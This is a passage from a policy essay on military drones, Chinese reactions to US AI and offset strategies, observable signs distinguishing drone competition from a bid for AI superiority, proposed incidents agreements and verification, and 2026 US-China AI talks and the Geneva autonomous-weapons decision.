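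*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* shows the strategy's influence on the PLA. It examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI published from 1988 to 2022. Interest was minimal until 2015 and then grew rapidly. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defense University wrote in 2016 that a country left behind in this field might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up". Hu was arguing for research, though theories of preventive war predict this kind of language from a government before it attacks.

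Official policy followed soon afterward. China's 2015 defense white paper expressed concern that major powers were speeding up their military transformation, which The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) describes as an apparent allusion to the Third Offset. Xi called for faster intelligentization in October 2017. A new white paper in 2019 placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon", as *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) notes.

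The timing doesn't prove that the Third Offset was the cause. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players at Go, a board game that originated in China. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo, which was not a weapon. The count also covers only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, so it would miss earlier work on automation or unmanned aircraft that used other words.

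Chinese work on AI and swarms began years before Hagel's speech. The Hoover Institution essay traces Chinese AI research to the 863 Plan, a state technology program of the late 1980s that four scientists proposed to Deng Xiaoping in 1986, partly in response to the American SDI program. The PLA-linked swarm patent application dates from 2009. Many of the PLA writers whom Iida quotes describe intelligentized war as an advanced form of "informatized" war, the network-based fighting for which they were already preparing. In an official history translated in Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, General Xu Qiliang credits Xi's insight into technological trends, though a general in his position would be expected to do so.

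The Third Offset and AlphaGo most likely made the PLA move faster in a direction it had already chosen. Soon after Hagel's speech, two Chinese military professors quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Perceptions Third Offset Strategy* saw even the American strategy as an expansion of existing policy.

The PLA, too, was reacting more to a possible lead than to delivered weapons. The Strategy Bridge's *杀手锏 and 跨越发展* describes the PLA's concern that American success could once again put China at a disadvantage. A 2018 NDU Press publication questioned whether autonomy and AI would give the US a lasting advantage, but Chinese experts remained worried. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) found that many of those writing between 2020 and 2022 thought the PLA was still behind, and that many doubted whether military AI could be trusted.

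China mostly responded by imitating the United States. Its 2017 national AI plan closely resembled White House documents from 2016. CETC, the developer of Atlas, flew swarms of 67, then 119, then 200 fixed-wing drones, the last in May 2018. China also looked for ways to attack American strengths. The Hoover Institution essay describes an exhibit at China's Military Museum in which a swarm attacks an aircraft carrier.

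| American program | What existed when the rival reacted | What the rival mainly feared | What it mainly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision strike | Test systems and new doctrines | Losing a conventional war in Europe | Designed similar systems and planned earlier thrusts into NATO's rear |
| SDI | A research program | Losing the ability to retaliate | Funded its own research, planned cheap countermeasures and negotiated |
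| Third Offset | A strategy and research projects | Falling behind for good | Adopted a national AI plan and developed swarms |

### Why drones are different

The Soviet Union and China both worried about an American technological lead that they might not be able to close. Cheap drones, such as a $5,000 quadcopter, give little reason for Hu's fear of never catching up, because China leads the world in making them and Russia has been quick to copy Ukraine's.

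Soviet engineers could defeat an enormously expensive shield with fairly cheap changes to their missiles, but small drones are also usually cheaper than the defenses against them. That favors copying the drones over trying to stop them, and it makes a drone race likely to continue even if neither side expects to win it.

Rivals can also see how drones perform in combat. Soviet analysts had to judge Assault Breaker from tests and articles, so they had to guess how well it would work in a war. Ukraine and Russia recover each other's drone wreckage every day, and Chinese engineers can study the results. A rival that knows how often FPV drones miss is less likely to wrongly conclude that they have transformed American power.

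Software is the exception. In 2017, Fan Gaoyue estimated that China was 20 to 30 years behind the United States in semiconductors and system software. Chinese AI has since come much closer to American AI, but nobody can judge a swarm's software from its wreckage as easily as they can judge its motors. If Beijing reacts as it did to the Third Offset, and as Moscow did to Assault Breaker, one impressive American swarm test could worry it more than the delivery of 100,000 FPV drones.

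## Agreements and signals that could separate drones from a bid for dominance

A government worried about a rival's drones can look for signs of the drones' purpose. It can also negotiate rules that would make those signs easier to read.

### What a rival can observe

Satellites can photograph drone factories, depots, launch sites and large exercises. A crashed drone shows roughly how far the model can fly and how much it can carry.

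Thomas Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), separates what a rival could check about unmanned ships and aircraft from what it probably couldn't. A rival can often see where a craft is, how it moves and whether it follows the usual rules around other vessels, and can sometimes see whether it carries weapons. It can't easily tell whether a person or software is steering, when the craft would open fire, or even which state controls it. Shugart also thinks the number of craft in an area is hard to check, because small drones are easy to hide. A government may therefore know a rival's factory output fairly well without knowing how many drones are within reach of its own bases.

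Inspections would not settle questions about software, because the owner could change the code on every drone the day after an inspector read it.

### Small chips and large datacenters

The clearest physical difference between a drone program and a superintelligence project is their computers. Jamming can cut a drone off from distant computers, so its software has to run on board. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study of Replicator, explains that running software on board forces designers to trade performance against battery power. By contrast, companies train frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, on thousands of linked chips in large datacenters.

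Suppose a drone's chip performs 10 trillion operations a second and a frontier model takes 10^26 operations to train. One chip would need more than 300,000 years to train the model. Ten million drones, about what Ukraine expects to build in 2026, could in principle do it in 12 days, but only if their chips could exchange results as fast as chips in a datacenter do, and drone radios are far too slow for that. A rival looking for a superintelligence project can therefore ignore the drones' own chips and look for datacenters, where the MAIM proposal also calls for states to be more open.

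This difference is less useful before the drones take off, because developers train drone software in datacenters too. According to the Belfer Center study, the United States has too little real data on Chinese forces to prepare autonomous weapons for a war over Taiwan, and should create artificial battlefields to make up for this. That work probably takes far less computing than training a frontier model, but an outsider may not be able to tell which of the two a datacenter is doing.

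The distinction weakens further if a frontier model plans the missions, because the most important part of the force would then be in the datacenter. The model could study satellite pictures, choose targets and routes for ten thousand drones, and load each drone's part of the plan before launch. Each drone would still carry only a cheap chip, and jamming would do little to disrupt the plan.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend carefully integrating AI into command and control as part of ordinary competition. A state that followed this advice could gradually move control of its drones into the datacenters that rivals watch for signs of a bid for dominance.

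General-purpose models already influence military decisions. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN story that during the Iran conflict that spring, American special operations analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. CNN cited four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. China could have seen troops approach the ship, but would not have known that they were sent because of a chatbot's mistake.

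### Signs of a bid for superiority

No single observation can settle what a drone program is for, so a rival would have to combine several.

| Sign | Ordinary competition | Bid for decisive superiority | How easily a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and basing | Mostly short-range drones near a front or threatened coast | Many long-range drones within reach of missile bases, submarine ports and command posts | Hard for a large force, but trucks and ships can bring small drones closer |
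| Targets practised | Vehicles, landing ships, air defenses | Mobile missile launchers, early-warning radars, submarines in port | Fairly hard outdoors, easy in simulation |
| Links to finding nuclear forces | Drones receive targets from scouts and battlefield sensors | Systems that track launchers or submarines send targets directly to drones | Easy to hide, because the link is only data |
| Human approval of attacks | A person approves each target, or software chooses within a small area | Software may attack across a whole country without approval | Very easy, because an update can change it |
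| Secrecy | The state hides designs and software but reveals the purpose and rough numbers | The state hides whole units, or the range of its main drones | Easy to publish false numbers, harder to hide large factories |
| Ties to frontier AI projects | Small onboard models and separate development teams | The newest frontier models design the drones or command the fleet from restricted datacenters | Easy to hide the work, hard to hide a large datacenter |

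Autonomy and secrecy get the most public attention, but both have ordinary explanations. A military may want autonomy because jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, and secrecy to keep an enemy guessing. The Belfer Center study defends the secrecy about Replicator but praises the Pentagon for publishing its policy on autonomous weapons. Rivals can learn from a published policy what rules American officers should follow, but not what the software will do.

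A direct link between launcher-tracking systems and long-range drones would be much more alarming, because it has fewer ordinary uses and would threaten a rival's second-strike force. But it is also among the easiest signs to hide. Exercises may be the best compromise between what is revealing and what is visible, since a state that wants its crews to be good at hunting launchers will probably have to train them outdoors at some point, where others could observe them.

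The signs also overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for superiority. It then observes long range, high autonomy and heavy secrecy, each three times as common in such bids as in ordinary programs. If the signs were independent, the chance would rise to 59%. But any force meant to fight across the Taiwan Strait under jamming would probably have all three. If they amount to one piece of evidence, the chance should rise only to about 14%.

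Now suppose the government sees the rival practising against mock missile launchers, which it expects in 60% of bids for dominance and 5% of ordinary programs. That alone would raise its suspicion of a bid from 5% to 39%. If it watched carefully and saw no such exercises, its suspicion would fall to about 2%. In the earlier worked example, sabotage against dispersed drone production made sense only above about 25%, so a false alarm about one exercise could be enough to make sabotage seem worthwhile.

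### Proposed rules for unmanned craft

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would set rules for how states' drones behave near one another. Their main model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to keep encounters between their ships and aircraft from escalating. A drone that has lost contact with its operator can't receive new orders, so its owner would program it in advance to follow the agreed rules.

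Ideally, a state would harm itself by breaking a rule on the use of drones. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a state announcing that its unmanned craft will return fire but never fire first. If every state followed this rule, no unmanned craft would start a fight. The rule would suit an armed patrol boat much better than a one-way attack drone, which cannot fire back.

Rules can also collapse if they put their followers at a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare limited how warships could attack merchant ships. Submarines had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A wartime rule requiring drones to wait for a human operator's approval could fail for the same reason once jamming cuts the link to the operator.

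The agreement could include a hotline and advance notice when a state sends autonomous craft into a disputed area. An officer who saw thirty unidentified drones approaching a missile base could then ask the other side about them. At 200 km/h, a drone 200 km away would take an hour to arrive, which is enough time for a call if the other side answers. According to Shugart, as of 2024 China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links and seemed to treat such links as a reward for better American behavior.

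Advance notice of drone exercises would help rivals interpret what they see. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead. A similar agreement for drones could set a threshold of, say, 500 long-range drones and require the country holding the exercise to give the place, dates and types of target. Rivals could check much of this by satellite, and an unannounced exercise would be a warning.

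States could also mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. Observers can see those missiles, but they can't verify a drone's software from a light that means "remotely piloted". Horowitz and Scharre add that even operators have sometimes misunderstood how autonomous their own systems were, which undermines the idea that a foreign crew could rely on a simple label.

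Another proposal is to keep autonomous craft out of particular areas. This works best where states already agree that an area is disputed. It is harder in places like the South China Sea, where a government might fear that withdrawing its drones would weaken its territorial claim.

Shugart suggests starting small, with the United States and friendly countries declaring rules for their own unmanned craft. Washington and Beijing would then make minor changes to their existing safety agreements, and later consider broader commitments, such as sharing radio frequencies, not blinding each other's sensors and keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned craft. Either side could suspend any of the broader commitments except the nuclear one. That exception is a little odd, because Shugart also says the presence of nuclear weapons is hard to verify. The ban may still be useful if neither side wants to arm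 unmanned craft with nuclear weapons anyway.

People have done little work on these ideas. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop held after CNAS received a $100,000 grant to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it.

### Verification

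Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge the main objection, which is that a rival can't verify limits on a drone's autonomy because it can't see the programming. They reply that it can see the drone's behavior. If the rules require a drone to stay 500 metres from crewed aircraft, for example, radar can show whether it does. A rival could also test compliance by flying close to the drone. However, Shugart points out that a military may provoke an unmanned craft to collect intelligence on how it reacts, so a test of the rules could look like preparation for an attack.

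The record of such agreements is mixed. The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of naval collisions, although Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. The United States and China signed agreements on air and naval encounters in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. India and China had several agreements to limit border tensions when their soldiers fought a deadly clash in 2020. Shugart thinks the limits on weapons may have prevented more deaths, since the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. He doubts that any agreement would have saved the American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in 2023, because Russia interfered with it on purpose.

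Horowitz and Scharre's reply is convincing about accidents, but it helps much less in distinguishing ordinary competition from a bid for superiority. A state preparing to destroy its rival's nuclear forces would have every reason to make its drones follow encounter rules until the day of the attack, so the rules would reduce crisis instability but reveal little about the purpose of the buildup.

Limits on range and basing would be more informative. A drone based in Taiwan with a range of 500 kilometres could attack an invasion fleet and nearby ports, but couldn't reach the missile silos in China's northern and western deserts, more than 1,500 kilometres away. China's export rules already use three hours of endurance as a dividing line, and a drone flying at 180 km/h covers 540 kilometres in that time. These limits wouldn't fully reassure China, because it has missile units closer to the coast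 and ships could carry the drones north. But moving hundreds of drones within reach of the silos would be much easier to detect than changing their software.

China may resist inspections even if it likes the rules. According to Shugart, Chinese officials tend to think verification favors the stronger side, and some Chinese experts believe the United States misused it against the Soviet Union. Chinese officials also prefer to establish trust before verification, whereas Western negotiators usually hope verification will create trust. Chinese worries are understandable, since in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials recommend AI talks partly because the talks could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities.

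### The talks between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20, two days after CNN published its story about the cargo ship. Huxiu suggests the two events are connected, though neither government has confirmed this. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

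Xi visited Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed it. The White House now uses "super intelligence" for both ordinary chatbots and the technology that MAIM is supposed to deter, which makes it harder to define a red line.

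The U.S. and China were still developing their direct alert channel on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's models, and the two governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing models. In September, Huxiu reported that they had not agreed on who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report.

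This arrangement may not clearly cover drones, because Bessent and He are economic officials and the proposed channel is about AI models. The United States and China separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If a software fault sent American drones toward a Chinese missile base, officials might first have to decide which channel to use.

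Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). On November 20, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

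Even a written version might change little for drones, because "involved" is vague. It covers both a pilot who chooses a tank and switches on terminal guidance and an officer who sends a thousand drones to search a province and attack whatever their software finds. Biden and Xi's agreement of November 2024 was narrower and clearer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes it as a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, and cites it as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

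### The UN decision in Geneva

On November 21, 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be legally binding. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported that a large majority favored binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

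The United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, and Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

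In The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), conference president Julien Thoni was more hopeful, saying the process should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That law governs how armies fight, including how they protect civilians, so any resulting agreement is unlikely to address whether a drone force threatens another country's nuclear deterrent. A long-range drone with a careful human operator could satisfy strict rules on autonomous weapons and still destroy a missile launcher.
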